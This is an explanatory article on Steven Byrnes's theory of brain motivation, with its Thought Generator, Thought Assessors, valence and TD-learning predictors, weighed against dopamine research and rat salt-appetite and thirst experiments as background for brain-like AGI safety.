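# The Thought Generator and Thought Assessors: Steven Byrnes's account of motivation

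## The parts of the model and how it handles one thought

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has proposed a theory of how the brain produces motivation. In his theory, the cortex produces thoughts, many learned predictors assess them, and inborn circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem keep or discard each thought. Byrnes set out the theory in 2022, in posts 4 to 7 of the online sequence "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety", and was still revising it in June 2026.

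The sequence is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and do more or less anything a person can. Byrnes thinks that someone may eventually build an AGI on learning algorithms like the brain's. Its builders would want it to have some motivations, such as being helpful, and not others, such as escaping human control, so it would help to know where motivations come from in the brain. Byrnes presents his answer as a hypothesis based on what he currently believes. It is not the consensus in neuroscience, and he says there never is one.

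### Some terms from machine learning

In supervised learning, a system makes a guess, receives the right answer, and adjusts itself so that its next guess is closer. Reinforcement learning is harder because the system never receives the right answer. It gets only a score, called the reward, which reflects how well things went but not what would have gone better. The system has to try things and do more of what scored well.

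Value is an estimate of reward still to come. For a hungry person, sitting down at a restaurant table has high value, even though they haven't eaten yet. Many reinforcement learning systems have an actor, which picks what to do, and a critic, which learns from past rewards to judge whether something is a good idea. Some also learn a model that predicts what leads to what, and can use it to test a plan before acting on it.

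Byrnes claims that the brain does model-based reinforcement learning, though he means the phrase loosely and doesn't commit to any particular textbook algorithm. People have a model of the world, which lets them predict that jumping in a lake will make them wet. They also learn by reinforcement, so a child who touches a hot stove probably won't do it again. The two work together, because the child now thinks of touching the stove as a bad idea and uses what it knows about kitchens to avoid it. In textbook algorithms, reward often depends only on the situation and the action taken, but in Byrnes's account it also depends on what the animal is thinking.

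### Two subsystems

The theory distinguishes the parts of the brain that learn from scratch from those that don't. According to Byrnes (2022), in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, the parts that learn from scratch make up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. Together they form the Learning Subsystem, and they include the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Their learning algorithms are innate, but the billions or trillions of adjustable values those algorithms change start out random, and the subsystem's early output is useless (perhaps it makes a newborn twitch).

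The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. Byrnes compares its contents to the "business logic" in tax software, a long list of rules for particular cases. One rule is to get goosebumps when cold. Another is to respond to undernourishment by producing a feeling of hunger, starting to reward the cortex for getting food, and cutting back on growth and fertility. Rules like the second are innate drives, and they supply the reward for learning elsewhere in the brain. Byrnes thinks a squirrel's cortex and a human's run roughly similar algorithms, and that the squirrel learns to behave like a squirrel largely because its brainstem rewards burying nuts.

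On Byrnes's account, the earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had both a simple learning cortex and a simple brainstem to steer it, so neither part is newer than the other. He therefore rejects the "lizard brain" theory of popular psychology, in which a mammalian brain sits on top of an older one, though he admits his model sounds a bit like it.

The division creates a problem for innate reactions, though. When a mouse sees a dark blob expanding overhead, the blob is probably a bird, and the mouse needs to run the first time it sees one, so the reaction has to be innate. The visual cortex may well learn to represent expanding dark blobs, but the genome doesn't determine in advance which neurons will do so, and therefore can't specify a connection from those neurons to the circuit for running away. Mice get around this with a second visual system in the brainstem, the superior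 colliculus, whose detectors are innate.

Inborn detectors can work for birds, but none could have evolved for debt, popularity or soy sauce. Yet just thinking about a debt can make someone's stomach turn, so circuits that contain no concept of debt somehow react to it.

### "I could open the window"

Byrnes (2023), in *[Valence series] 1. Introduction*, gives the example of someone sitting in a stuffy room who thinks of opening the window. The model handles this thought in six steps.

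1. The Thought Generator, roughly the cortex, settles on the thought. "Thought" is a broad word here and covers whatever the cortex is representing at that moment: the sight of the window and the stale air as well as the idea of getting up.
2. The Thought Assessors take the thought as input. Each one is a learned predictor of one particular Steering Subsystem signal. Byrnes supposes that there are hundreds or thousands of them, mostly in the striatum and its neighbours. One predicts valence, the signal for whether the thought is worth keeping, and its output is the valence guess. The others make visceral predictions, about things like goosebumps, salivation or cortisol.
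3. Together these outputs form the scorecard. It has the same entries whatever the thought is about. For the window it might read: fairly good overall, slight chance of goosebumps, no salivation.
4. The Steering Subsystem runs an innate calculation on the scorecard and on its own information about pain, temperature, hunger and so on. Out come hormones, reflexes and the actual valence, which may or may not match the valence guess.
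5. If the valence is positive, the thought stays and strengthens, and any motor commands in it are likely to go out. The person gets up. If it is negative, the thought drops away and the Thought Generator comes up with another, partly at random ("nah, I'll keep it closed").
6. Both learned parts update. The assessors shift their predictions towards the signals that actually arrived, and the Thought Generator becomes more likely to produce thoughts that earn positive valence. If the window turns out to face a building site, the idea will have less pull tomorrow.

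The scorecard gets around the problem with debt. The genome only has to specify that a certain predictor trains on the goosebumps signal and sends its output back to the goosebumps circuit. The predictor learns which cortical neurons are useful for that prediction, so the genome doesn't have to specify which ones stand for "window" or "draught". Byrnes's example is a picture of kittens shivering in cold rain. The neurons that encode it belong to his world-model and help him reason about kittens. The assessor for crying also receives their activity, and over the years it has learned that this activity tends to precede tears. So Byrnes can bring on tears by imagining the kittens, though no innate circuit in his brain represents a kitten.

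The Steering Subsystem's only information comes from its own senses and the scorecard, so it treats two thoughts with the same scorecard the same way, however different their content.

In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone finds this the most surprising part of the framework. He treats it as an answer to a version of the symbol grounding problem, the question of how abstract symbols connect to things in the world. He also calls the theory "far from validated in its details" and expects that testing it would require very large brain-mapping projects.

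Byrnes describes the Thought Generator's output as a mixture of constraints and choices. The constraints come from predictive learning. The cortex constantly predicts its next sensory input and corrects its world-model when the prediction fails. A person at a desk in Boston can imagine scuba-diving off Madagascar but can't believe that they are doing it right now. Nobody can picture a static spinning spherical octagon, because the concepts contradict each other. A bad itch is also a constraint, because it keeps drawing attention back to it. Within these limits, a person can still plan, remember, whistle or zone out, and reinforcement learning shapes which thoughts come up. Byrnes thinks the brain also has some ability to replace the bad part of a thought and keep the good part, so that "open the window" might become "open the other window".

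Byrnes compares the Learning Subsystem and the Steering Subsystem to two gears in one machine. The Learning Subsystem can't hold on to a thought that gets strongly negative valence, and the Steering Subsystem doesn't understand the world or have goals for the future. So he considers it a plain error to picture them as a clever cortex arguing with a primitive brainstem.

### One thought after another

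In this model, a brain mostly compares options by thinking of them one after another. Byrnes gives the example of an imaginary fish swimming home to its cave. At a fork in the kelp, its thought changes from "I am swimming left to my cave" to "I am swimming right and going to the reef". The new thought gets a valence, as any thought does. If it seems worse than the old thought, the old one returns and the fish continues left, perhaps with a tiny twitch to the right. If it seems better, it stays and the fish turns right.

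Thoughts take turns, according to Byrnes, because each one is a pattern across practically the whole cortex. "I'll go to the gym" and "I'll go to the café" need different activity in the same pools of neurons, so they can't both be fully present at once. He compares this to a Hopfield network, a simple artificial memory that can store a dozen patterns but settle into only one at a time. Some competition runs in parallel. Weak local activity can start in one patch of cortex and spread, over a tenth of a second or so, until it displaces the current thought. But he doubts that parallel competition gets very far before one thought has to take over.

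Byrnes relies mainly on introspection for evidence, and he thinks it makes the point obvious. He also mentions one experiment, which Adam Johnson and David Redish published in 2007. Johnson (2008) describes it in full in *On the use of cognitive maps*. Rats ran laps for food on two mazes. One had four T-junctions in a row, and the correct route stayed the same for the day. After a mistake at the last junction, a rat had to travel more than three metres before it could try again. The other maze had a single junction, and a tone on the way there indicated which side had food.

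Electrodes recorded 237 cells in the hippocampus (which Byrnes counts as cortex) from three rats over four sessions. Many hippocampal cells are place cells, each of which fires mainly when the animal is in a particular spot, so an experimenter can work out from the firing where the rat is. When a rat paused at the junction, this decoded position stopped matching the rat's actual position and swept ahead down one arm, then down the other. The sweeps lasted about 0.15 seconds each and took up only about 9% of the time the rats spent at the junction. They ran forward far more than backward, and they did not run down both arms at once.

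That last result is the relevant one for Byrnes, and later work has found similar results. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI, 2020) describes an experiment by Loren Frank and colleagues in which place cells for the left and right arms of a maze fired alternately as a rat approached the junction, switching up to eight times a second.

But the alternation now seems much more general than decision-making. Vollan, Gardner and colleagues (2025), in *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space*, recorded from 16 rats looking for scattered food in an open box with no junction. In the entorhinal cortex, a major source of input to the hippocampus, sweeps alternated between left and right in about 80% of successive triplets, against 61% in shuffled data. The sweeps pointed into places that the rats had never visited and couldn't reach, and they persisted in REM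 sleep. Nakano, Barry and Clopath (2026), in *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences*, simulated an entorhinal signal that swung 20 degrees to either side of the animal's heading and ignored the maze walls. Standard decoding turned this signal into clear sweeps down the left and right arms. They found the same alternation in real recordings, both on return runs, where the correct route was fixed, and at a corner where the rat could go only one way.

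So a left-right sweep is not, by itself, evidence that the rat is weighing its options. Nakano and colleagues also point out that the sweeps in the work from Frank's laboratory did not predict which way the animal went. Eight switches a second is also rather fast for thoughts that, by Byrnes's rough guess, need about a tenth of a second just to spread.

One detail in the older experiment still fits the deliberation story better. On the maze with the fixed route, sweeps went both ways on early laps, then the ones into the unrewarded arm faded as the run became automatic. On the maze where the tone changed which arm was correct from lap to lap, sweeps kept going both ways. A blind oscillation doesn't obviously predict this difference, though the data come from only three rats. Nobody measured the step most important to Byrnes's account, in which the brain evaluates an option and drops it. Johnson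 said the critical test would be to record from the downstream areas that might use the sweeps.

### Valence, pleasure and a possible tautology

Valence is the brain's overall judgment of the current thought. The brain keeps the thought if its valence is positive and discards it if negative. Valence applies to thoughts rather than activities, so two thoughts about the same trip can differ: "I'll go to the gym and keep my New Year's resolution" may have positive valence, and "I'll go to that loud, cold, smelly gym" negative. In machine-learning terms, valence is a mix of reward and value. It can act like reward, as when pain lowers it directly, or like value, as when walking to the shop appeals because there will be sweets at the end.

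Valence is different from pleasure. Getting out of a comfortable chair to open a window isn't enjoyable, but the thought of doing it includes the fresh air to come, and that can be enough to give it positive valence. A back massage also has positive valence, because something good is happening now, but people would call only the massage a pleasure. A thought can also have negative valence without hurting. Someone working on an equation thinks "what if I subtract 3 from both sides? No, that won't work" and moves on. That thought had negative valence because it went nowhere. Byrnes believes that valence and pleasure correspond to different signals in different parts of the brain.

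The claim that people act on a thought exactly when its valence is positive is mostly a definition, and Byrnes himself says it should feel almost tautological. If someone did a thing they purely dreaded, he would say that something must have motivated them, even if it was only the idea of getting it over with, so no behaviour could count against the claim.

Byrnes claims that many systems in the brain converge on one signal, carried by real neurons, and that this signal makes whole thoughts persist or vanish, whether they are plans, memories or tunes. This claim could be wrong, and Byrnes accepts that the signal's existence is open to dispute. Selection might instead happen in many separate loops, each with its own local competition and no shared evaluation. In that case, "valence" would only be a convenient summary of what people do.

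Anxious rumination and pain stay in mind even though they are aversive, whereas negative valence should push a thought out of mind. Byrnes attributes this to a separate mechanism, involuntary attention. He may well be right, but then a lingering unpleasant thought counts as evidence against the theory only if someone can measure valence and involuntary attention independently.

### Why have separate assessors at all?

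A commenter on the sequence asked why the brain would need a second learned module to judge thoughts, since the Thought Generator already receives the actual valence and learns from it.

Byrnes replied that judging a plan and finding one are different tasks. Judging means estimating how far a course of action would serve the organism's biological fitness, and finding means coming up with courses of action that score well on that estimate. Both tasks benefit from learning, but the two kinds of learning conflict. If the learning rule for finding plans could also change how plans are judged, the quickest way to a good score would be to give every plan the top score. This is wireheading, getting the reward by tampering with the measure of success. Byrnes grants that people do this to some extent, but a theory of the brain has to explain why they don't all do it permanently within five minutes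 of birth.

The argument is convincing about training signals but weaker on anatomy. Artificial actors and critics often share most of a single network while learning from different errors, and a brain could in principle do the same. But the interface problem is another answer to the commenter. The Steering Subsystem has to assign an actual valence to a thought about debt, and it can't interpret activity in the cortex. Without the assessors, it could respond only to what its own senses detect, and the Thought Generator would get no useful evaluation of most of what people think about.

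## Fetching a sweater: how an assessor learns what to predict

The assessors start out useless and the Steering Subsystem depends on them, but it can still give them useful corrections from birth because training only requires hindsight. Although no innate circuit can foresee an electric shock from a new gadget, one can easily detect a shock that has just happened and then signal that freezing would have been right a moment earlier.

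### Learning to flinch

Byrnes builds the assessor from a simpler part that he calls a short-term predictor. Suppose a golfer often gets hit in the face half a second after someone yells "Fore!" Before long, the golfer will flinch at the shout. The predictor's output is the command to flinch, and it receives two kinds of signal. The context signals carry any information that might help, such as sights, sounds and the knowledge that this is a golf course. The supervisor signal arrives slightly later and indicates what the output should have been.

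In a crude version of the learning, the predictor tracks which context signals tend to fire about 0.3 seconds before the supervisor does and strengthens their connections to the output. The colour of the golfer's socks is also in the context, but it doesn't help predict the supervisor's signal, so its connection stays weak. Real neurons could do this with a "three-factor" rule, in which a connection changes according to the activity and timing of the context, the output and the supervisor.

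An innate detector like the one that makes mice run from birds could also trigger a flinch, and it would work the first time. But only a predictor can learn to flinch at the low ceiling of a cave that opened up last week.

The predictor also learns much faster than it could from reward, because the supervisor specifies the correction, in this case that the flinch command was too weak. With only a reward, the golfer would have to learn by trial and error whether to flinch, shout or do something else. In machine-learning terms, the supervisor provides a gradient, which gives the direction to adjust each connection to reduce the error. Some tasks have no such signal. When a mathematician's proof fails, for example, no signal contains the correct next step. Byrnes expects that evolution used supervised learning wherever it could, and this kind of learning suits an assessor because an assessor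 has one definite signal to predict.

### Predicting further ahead

A flinch needs only a fraction of a second of warning, but an animal benefits from producing digestive enzymes well before it eats. In the July 2024 revision of *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 5. The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning*, Byrnes has the predictor learn to predict further ahead by using its own output as the supervisory signal, except when an innate circuit intervenes.

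Most of the time, the enzyme circuit is in defer-to-predictor mode. The predictor's output sets how much enzyme the body makes, and the same output returns to the predictor as its supervisory signal. Innate rules sometimes switch the circuit to override mode. Regardless of the prediction, they raise production if the animal is eating and has too few enzymes, and lower it if production has been high for a long time and no food has appeared.

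Byrnes imagines an ancient worm digging in the seabed for many minutes while little changes around it. In defer-to-predictor mode, the predictor's guess is also the supervisor signal, so there is no error and the predictor learns nothing, however long this lasts. It learns only from overrides. If upward overrides outnumber downward ones, the guess rises until the two roughly balance. A predictor that looks only 0.3 seconds ahead thus learns to predict a meal ten minutes away.

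Byrnes takes a human example from the psychiatrist David Burns's book *Feeling Great*. As a schoolboy with a fear of heights, Burns stood at the top of a twelve-foot ladder while his drama teacher waited below. He was terrified for about fifteen minutes, and then the fear vanished. On Byrnes's reading, the fear predictors kept receiving the same context and giving the same strong output, until an innate circuit overrode them because nothing was happening and fear uses a lot of energy. The override returned Burns's heart rate and cortisol to normal. This made the predictors' output wrong, and the error retrained them. Byrnes calls this "speculation piled on top of speculation", though he believes it. The story doesn't rule out simpler explanations, such as a fear response that runs down by itself.

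### The sweater

Byrnes is downstairs and feels cold. He thinks "I'll go put on my cozy sweater", walks upstairs for thirty seconds, and puts it on. Once the sweater is on, innate circuits for warmth and touch detect something good and override valence with a high value. During the walk, those circuits provide no evidence either way, so the Steering Subsystem adopts the valence guess, and he keeps climbing because that guess is positive.

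A simple formula shows how the guess gets to be positive. Call the valence guess v and the supervisor s, and let α be the learning rate, which sets how far one error moves the guess:

v ← v + α(s − v)

As an illustration with invented numbers, take α = 0.5, a starting guess of 0 and an override of +10. The first time the sweater goes on, the guess rises from 0 to 5. The second trip brings it to 7.5 and the third to 8.75. On the stairs, s equals v, so the error is zero and the guess doesn't change. (A guess of 0 is no reason to climb the stairs, so something else has to motivate the first trip, perhaps a suggestion from someone else.)

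The thought can also change on the way. Suppose that on the fourth trip he remembers that the sweater is in the wash, and this new thought gets a valence guess of 1. The predictor then uses 1 as the target for its guess a moment earlier, even though there has been no override. With the same α, the guess for fetching the sweater drops from 8.75 to 4.875.

Correcting an earlier prediction with a later one is the central idea of temporal difference (TD) learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning. The textbook formula is:

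V(now) ← V(now) + α[r + γV(next) − V(now)]

Here V is value, r is the reward just received, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Byrnes leaves out discounting for simplicity. He also applies TD learning, which most people associate only with reward, to signals like cortisol and goosebumps.

In the simplest textbook version, each moment is a separate state with its own value, so thirty seconds of stairs divided into 0.1-second intervals makes 300 states. The first trip changes the value of the last state only, the second trip reaches the one before it, and the bottom of the stairs gets no value until the 300th trip. Textbooks also describe faster variants, but Byrnes thinks the brain can usually avoid the problem. What he sees and hears changes as he climbs, but the idea that he's on his way to put on a sweater stays in his mind throughout. The cortical neurons that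 represent this idea are part of the context and are active both at the bottom of the stairs and when the sweater goes on. When the override strengthens their connections to the valence predictor, the guess for the whole trip goes up all at once.

A vacation could work the same way over several months. Someone who books in March for August won't think about the trip the whole time, but the concept "my vacation" is active both when they book and when they're on the beach. A wonderful week can therefore make booking the next vacation more appealing, without a chain of predictions through the months in between.

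This shortcut only requires the concept to be active at the start and the end, so thinking on the stairs about lunch doesn't disrupt the learning. But the bedroom, the drawer and the song on the radio are also part of the context when the sweater goes on, and the learning rule has to assign credit to the right part.

### The next override or the sum of all rewards?

Textbook reinforcement learning defines value as the expected sum of future rewards. In Byrnes's circuit, the valence guess predicts the next override, whenever it comes. He expects the brain to do something between the two, or something different from both, but closer to his version.

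Often it makes no difference whether an assessor predicts the next reward or the sum of future rewards. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, received a single reward at the end of each game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so the next reward and the sum were the same.

The two versions give different results for a stubbed toe. Suppose the pain is worth −5 per second. If it lasts 20 seconds, the sum is −100, and if it lasts 40 seconds, the sum is −200, but the next override is −5 in both cases. Byrnes says that he doesn't think of the longer pain as twice as bad, and that five minutes later he wouldn't remember which was which. He connects this to the peak-end rule, the psychological finding that people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end. This evidence is about memory, but the valence guess is about what to do next, so the evidence supports his version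 only weakly.

Byrnes defines reward differently from the textbooks, as the "ground truth for what the value function should be right now", and it has to reflect the animal's prospects as well as its present circumstances. This definition lets a predictor of the next override distinguish between plans, which would otherwise seem to require the sum. Suppose a child could go to the kitchen for one jelly bean or for a bag of fifty. The first bean tastes the same either way, but a child holding the bag has better prospects, so the override can be higher even before the child tastes anything. The Steering Subsystem can't count beans, but the scorecard could presumably include a prediction that more sweetness is coming. Fetching one bean and fetching a bag are also different thoughts, so the assessor can learn a different guess for each.

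This answer works, but it requires the innate circuits to evaluate the future as well as detect what has just happened. It also makes the theory harder to test. Byrnes points out that if reward can depend on value, each version can imitate the other. An example like the stubbed toe then can't show which version is right, though he doesn't think the choice matters much.

### Could the circuit oscillate?

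A commenter on the post raised a more technical objection. A predictor that looks 0.3 seconds ahead and is trained on its own output makes no error as long as its output now matches its output 0.3 seconds later. A constant output satisfies this, but so does any signal that repeats every 0.3 seconds, such as a sine wave or a square wave, and nothing in defer-to-predictor mode favours the constant. The commenter added that if the loop amplified errors even slightly, small fluctuations would grow, and wondered whether epileptic seizures might be an example.

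Byrnes agreed that an oscillating output would have zero error. But he treats the predictor as a mathematical function of its context and its adjustable connections. If the context is constant and the connections barely change, the function has to keep giving the same output. The output could oscillate only if the connections changed within a fraction of a second, and he expects them to take several seconds. He also thinks seizures have many causes and often start in brain areas that don't make this kind of prediction.

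The commenter replied that such slow learning would be useless if overrides lasted only a second or so each week. Byrnes thinks they usually last longer. Burns probably stayed on the ladder for another five or ten seconds after he calmed down, and the hippocampus can replay an important experience many times. Slow learning also allows fast reactions, because a trained golfer can flinch instantly even if no connection is changing. The commenter granted that learning speed and reaction speed are separate but pointed out that people learn to flinch from few examples. A quiet life might contain fewer than 10,000 flinches, so the learning can't be arbitrarily slow.

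Byrnes's argument holds when the context is constant, but the cortex has many rhythms. A predictor that received something like the alternating sweeps in the rat hippocampus as context could learn to follow them. Still, zero error only means that an oscillation could continue once it had started. Overrides that arrived at random points in the cycle would tend to cancel it out. Byrnes says he has only run through the algorithm in his head. The toy circuit is small enough that a simulation would answer much of this.

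### Where the predictors might be

Byrnes places the predictors in what he calls the extended striatum, which includes the putamen, the nucleus accumbens, the lateral septum and part of the amygdala. Neurons in the cortex supply the context, and striatal neurons produce the output, which goes down to the hypothalamus and brainstem. Dopamine neurons carry the supervisory signal back up, though they might carry the error instead, a difference he doesn't think matters here. Each assessor needs its own loop, including a separate dopamine signal.

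In an earlier post, *Big picture of phasic dopamine*, Byrnes had already sorted dopamine loops by the signal they learn from. Some learn from ordinary reward, and others from a reward specific to one subsystem. A third group, which includes a loop in the amygdala for flinching, learns from a supervisory signal.

The 2022 version of the theory also put predictors in the medial prefrontal cortex. Experimenters had found that dopamine neurons respond to many different things, and Byrnes thought this was because hundreds or thousands of assessors had separate teaching signals. He withdrew much of this explanation in January 2023, after Nathaniel Daw, a computational neuroscientist at Princeton, questioned it. Byrnes now thinks it applies to neurons on the fringes of the midbrain's dopamine areas, and that the fine-grained variety experimenters usually measure has a different cause.

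### One dopamine signal or many?

The standard theory has a single signal. *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward*, an article on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, describes the 1997 study behind it. Monkeys saw a light and then got juice or a bit of apple. At first their dopamine neurons fired at the reward. After training, the neurons fired at the light instead, and if no reward followed, their activity dipped. This pattern fits a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal expects and the reward it gets, and it matches the error in TD learning.

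In 2019, Daw, Ilana Witten and colleagues published recordings of dopamine neurons in mice navigating a virtual maze. Towers appeared to the left and right as a mouse ran down a corridor, and it got water if it turned towards the side with more towers. As the mouse ran, different neurons responded to different things, including its position, its direction of view and towers on one side. They responded much more alike when the water came.

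Their explanation, published in 2024, is what Byrnes calls the closest match to his theory in the literature. Each dopamine neuron gets information about only some features of the situation and computes its own part of the error:

δᵢ = r/N + wᵢ(γφᵢ′ − φᵢ)

Here φᵢ is a feature such as "tower on the left", φᵢ′ is the same feature a moment later, wᵢ is the feature's weight in predicting reward, and N is the number of neurons. While the mouse is running, the reward r is zero, so each neuron responds only to its own feature. When the reward arrives, all the neurons respond to it. Their responses add up to the textbook error.

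The researchers tested this on neurons that seemed to respond to the sight of a tower. A new tower makes a correct choice more likely if it appears on the side that already has more towers, and less likely if it appears on the other side. If the neurons were responding only to the sight of a tower, their responses should be the same in both cases. They responded much more strongly to towers on the side that already had more.

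This fits Byrnes's picture of loops between the striatum and the dopamine neurons, but the model has only one reward and predicts only one thing, which corresponds to valence. It explains the variety among dopamine neurons without any assessors for salivation or goosebumps. If neighbouring dopamine neurons were teaching different predictions, their responses to the water would probably have differed more than they did. The closest match in the literature therefore supports the valence assessor but not the rest of the scorecard.

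Anatomy is also a problem, because a single dopamine neuron branches through roughly a cubic millimetre of striatum and the dopamine then spreads further. It's hard to see how neighbouring predictors could receive separate error signals. A 2023 simulation, *Feasibility of dopamine as a vector-valued feedback signal in the basal ganglia*, shows that even such a diffuse projection can in principle carry many errors at once in a usable form, but not that the brain uses it that way.

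The evidence for separate signals is better when comparing whole regions. In *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons*, Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) recorded from single dopamine neurons and found that groups projecting to different parts of the striatum carry distinct signals. According to The Transmitter, some dopamine neurons in the tail of the striatum respond to threats but not to reward, and others seem to signal errors in predicting actions. Jesse Goldberg and colleagues found dopamine signals in songbirds for mistakes in the bird's own singing, which closely resemble Byrnes's special reward for one subsystem.

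Some of these cases have other possible explanations. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* (2024) reports visual signals in dopamine neurons that project to the dorsomedial striatum. These signals could come through the striatum, as the feature-specific model predicts, or from the superior colliculus, which Byrnes places in the Steering Subsystem. *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning*, a theoretical paper from Oxford, tries to account for the tail of the striatum by changing what dopamine optimises, adding a penalty for departing from default behaviour.

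Some neuroscientists doubt that dopamine signals reward prediction errors. Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues have proposed that it prompts an animal to look back for the cause of something meaningful, and their model predicted dopamine release better than the classic model in 11 experiments. Joe Paton, another neuroscientist, says that suitably adjusted versions of the standard theory can explain most of those results. Namboodiri also objects that TD learning would require an animal to track the time since every cue that might matter, which he considers impossible. This objection applies less to Byrnes's version, because an idea that lasts from the bottom of the stairs to the sweater removes the need to track the time in between.

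More recent work has mostly supported the idea that dopamine teaches through prediction errors. According to The Transmitter's *Reward learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, Naoshige Uchida and colleagues found that the dopamine circuit performs computations that neuroscientists had usually attributed to higher brain areas. Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes (2025), in *Dopamine and learning*, discuss an experiment that confirmed that dopamine drives learning through a prediction error and not simply by making the reward seem more valuable. Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026), in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, argue that dopamine also directly drives an animal's response to a cue. That would fit fairly well with Byrnes's model, in which valence both trains the brain and determines what it does next.

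The error doesn't have to be only about reward. In *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*, Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024) defend prediction errors but call the original account "probably too simple". *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors*, a 2025 review, considers how dopamine helps animals learn associations beyond value. But experiments have so far found only a handful of distinct teaching signals, for things like reward, threat and movement, and Byrnes's scorecard needs hundreds.

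## Salt-deprived and thirsty rats: when innate circuits overrule a learned guess

Visceral predictions should matter most when the valence guess is out of date. An animal's needs can change quickly, so that it badly needs something it has learned to avoid. Psychologists call the resulting change in motivation revaluation. Rats sometimes revalue things instantly and sometimes only after new experience, and Byrnes thinks his model can explain the difference.

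### A cue for disgusting salt water

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats with metal levers that came out of the cage wall. One lever appeared with a sound, and then a tube squirted salt water into the rat's mouth. The water was three times as salty as the sea, and the rats found it disgusting. Another lever, on the opposite wall, was followed by sugar water, and a third was followed by nothing. Pressing the levers had no effect on what the rats got. The rats soon learned to nibble the sugar lever and turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

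After at least 50 pairings of lever and taste, the experimenters injected two drugs that imitate the body's signals of severe salt deficiency, a state these rats had never been in. The next day they presented the levers without any salt or sugar. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went over to it, sniffed it and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers hardly changed, so the drugs had not simply made them more active.

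The rats tasted the salt water again only afterwards. They seemed to enjoy it, with about 40 times as many positive reactions, such as sticking out the tongue, as on any earlier day. But tasting it didn't make the lever any more attractive. Once their salt levels had recovered, the lever lost its appeal, although they hadn't tasted the strong solution since the day of the test.

The learning rule from the sweater example can't produce this result by itself. Dozens of disgusting squirts would have pushed the valence guess for the lever well below zero, and nothing pleasant had happened yet to raise it.

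### Thirsty rats that ignored sugar water

Other rats failed at a seemingly easier version of the same task. *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992) describes earlier experiments by Dickinson and Dawson, who trained hungry rats to press a lever and pull a chain, one for sugar water and the other for food pellets. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and stopped giving either reward, so the rats had to rely on what they had already learned.

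The thirsty rats pressed a lever that had earned sugar water more often than one that had earned dry pellets, but only if they had previously consumed both while thirsty. Dickinson and Dawson called this incentive learning. An animal has to consume something in a given state to learn what it is worth in that state.

Lopez and colleagues found the same pattern when rats went from very thirsty to not thirsty. In two nearly identical experiments with 16 rats each, they first let the rats taste a flavoured drink, either when thirsty or when sated with water. All the rats then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for that drink. During the test, half were thirsty and half were sated, and the lever delivered nothing.

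| State when first tasting the drink | State in the test | Presses in the test, as % of the last training session |
|---|---|---|
| Sated | Sated | 40% |
| Thirsty | Sated | 107% |
| Sated | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |

Only the rats that had already tasted the drink while sated slowed down when they were sated again. The 107% score wasn't reliably different from the scores of the thirsty rats. When the drink was available again, both sated groups slowed down relative to the thirsty ones, so being sated made the drink less appealing once they could taste it.

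In another experiment, 36 rats earned one drink with the lever and a different one with the chain. Each rat had tasted one of the drinks while sated, and in the test it cut back selectively on the action that had earned that drink. So the rats must have learned which action led to which drink.

### Two routes for revaluation

In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Byrnes proposes that a change in the body can affect motivation through a learned or an innate route.

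The learned route depends on the valence guess. Feeling thirsty is part of a rat's thought, so the valence assessor can learn that thirst combined with sugar water is good. Rats that drank sugar water while thirsty had learned this before they saw the lever. Later they learned that the lever leads to sugar water, which changed their world-model but not the assessor. In the test, a thirsty rat thinks of pressing the lever and getting sugar water. The valence guess is high, the Steering Subsystem defers to it, and the rat presses the lever.

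The innate route doesn't need this experience. The assessors make the same visceral predictions as before, but the Steering Subsystem responds to them differently. Byrnes supposes that it contains a rule like "if salt is low and a taste of salt is coming, issue positive valence". Salt deficiency can kill, so evolution would favor an innate rule over trial and error. During training, the rats had plenty of salt, so the rule had no effect. After the injections, the rule put the Steering Subsystem into override mode and replaced the negative guess. A similar rule could put a nauseous person off ordering a cake.

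The untrained thirsty rats could use neither route. They had never drunk sugar water while thirsty, so their valence assessor had no relevant training. They had innate circuits that make drinking rewarding when thirsty, and a world-model in which the lever led to a drink. But on Byrnes's account, no visceral prediction of drinking reached the Steering Subsystem when they thought of pressing the lever, so those circuits could not respond to what the rats knew about it.

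An older experiment supports putting the salt rule outside the cortex. Rats without a neocortex (most of the cortex, but not the hippocampus) still changed their response to learned cues when they developed a salt appetite, according to *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014). But Byrnes's visceral assessors take their input from the cortex, so in these rats they must have used input from the remaining cortex or from another source.

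### Why a few seconds might matter

Byrnes's main explanation for the missing prediction is the distance between the lever and the drink. In the salt experiment, the lever stayed out for eight seconds and the squirt came as it retracted. A rat that pressed for sugar water had to walk to a small compartment called the magazine, push open a flap and start drinking. Byrnes proposes that visceral predictions drop to almost nothing when a few seconds, some distractions or a few extra steps come before the outcome. The valence guess still works for much more distant outcomes. Someone who needs a job before their crush will date them can feel motivated to spell-check a cover letter, but their heart won't race while they do it.

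He also estimates that the valence assessor takes up perhaps 20% of the extended striatum in rodents, while each visceral assessor takes up only a tiny fraction of 1%.

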